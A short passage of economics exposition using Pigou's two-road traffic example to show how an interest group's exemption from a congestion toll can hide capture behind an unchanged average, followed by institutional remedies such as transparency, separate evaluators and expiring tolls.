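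Capture may not show up in the main measure. Suppose a fleet with 40% of Pigou's drivers obtains an exemption from the toll. The whole fleet takes the second road, and other drivers join until half of all traffic is there. The average trip is still 45 minutes, so the toll appears to work perfectly. But the revenue averages only 3 minutes' worth per driver. Counting travel time, the toll and an equal refund, the cost is 27 minutes for each fleet driver and 57 for everyone else. Without the exemption, it would be 45 for all of them.

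This is a strong reason to restrict the evaluator's power, but without an evaluator all the drivers would stay at 60. Simple remedies reduce the risk of error, because setting a toll requires estimating one number, while assigning every driver a route requires far more information. It also helps if a different body from the one that sets the toll judges the results. Publishing the rules and a record of every payment would let other drivers discover that the fleet paid nothing. If the toll expires after a year unless the authority renews it, the fleet would also have to defend its exemption in public.
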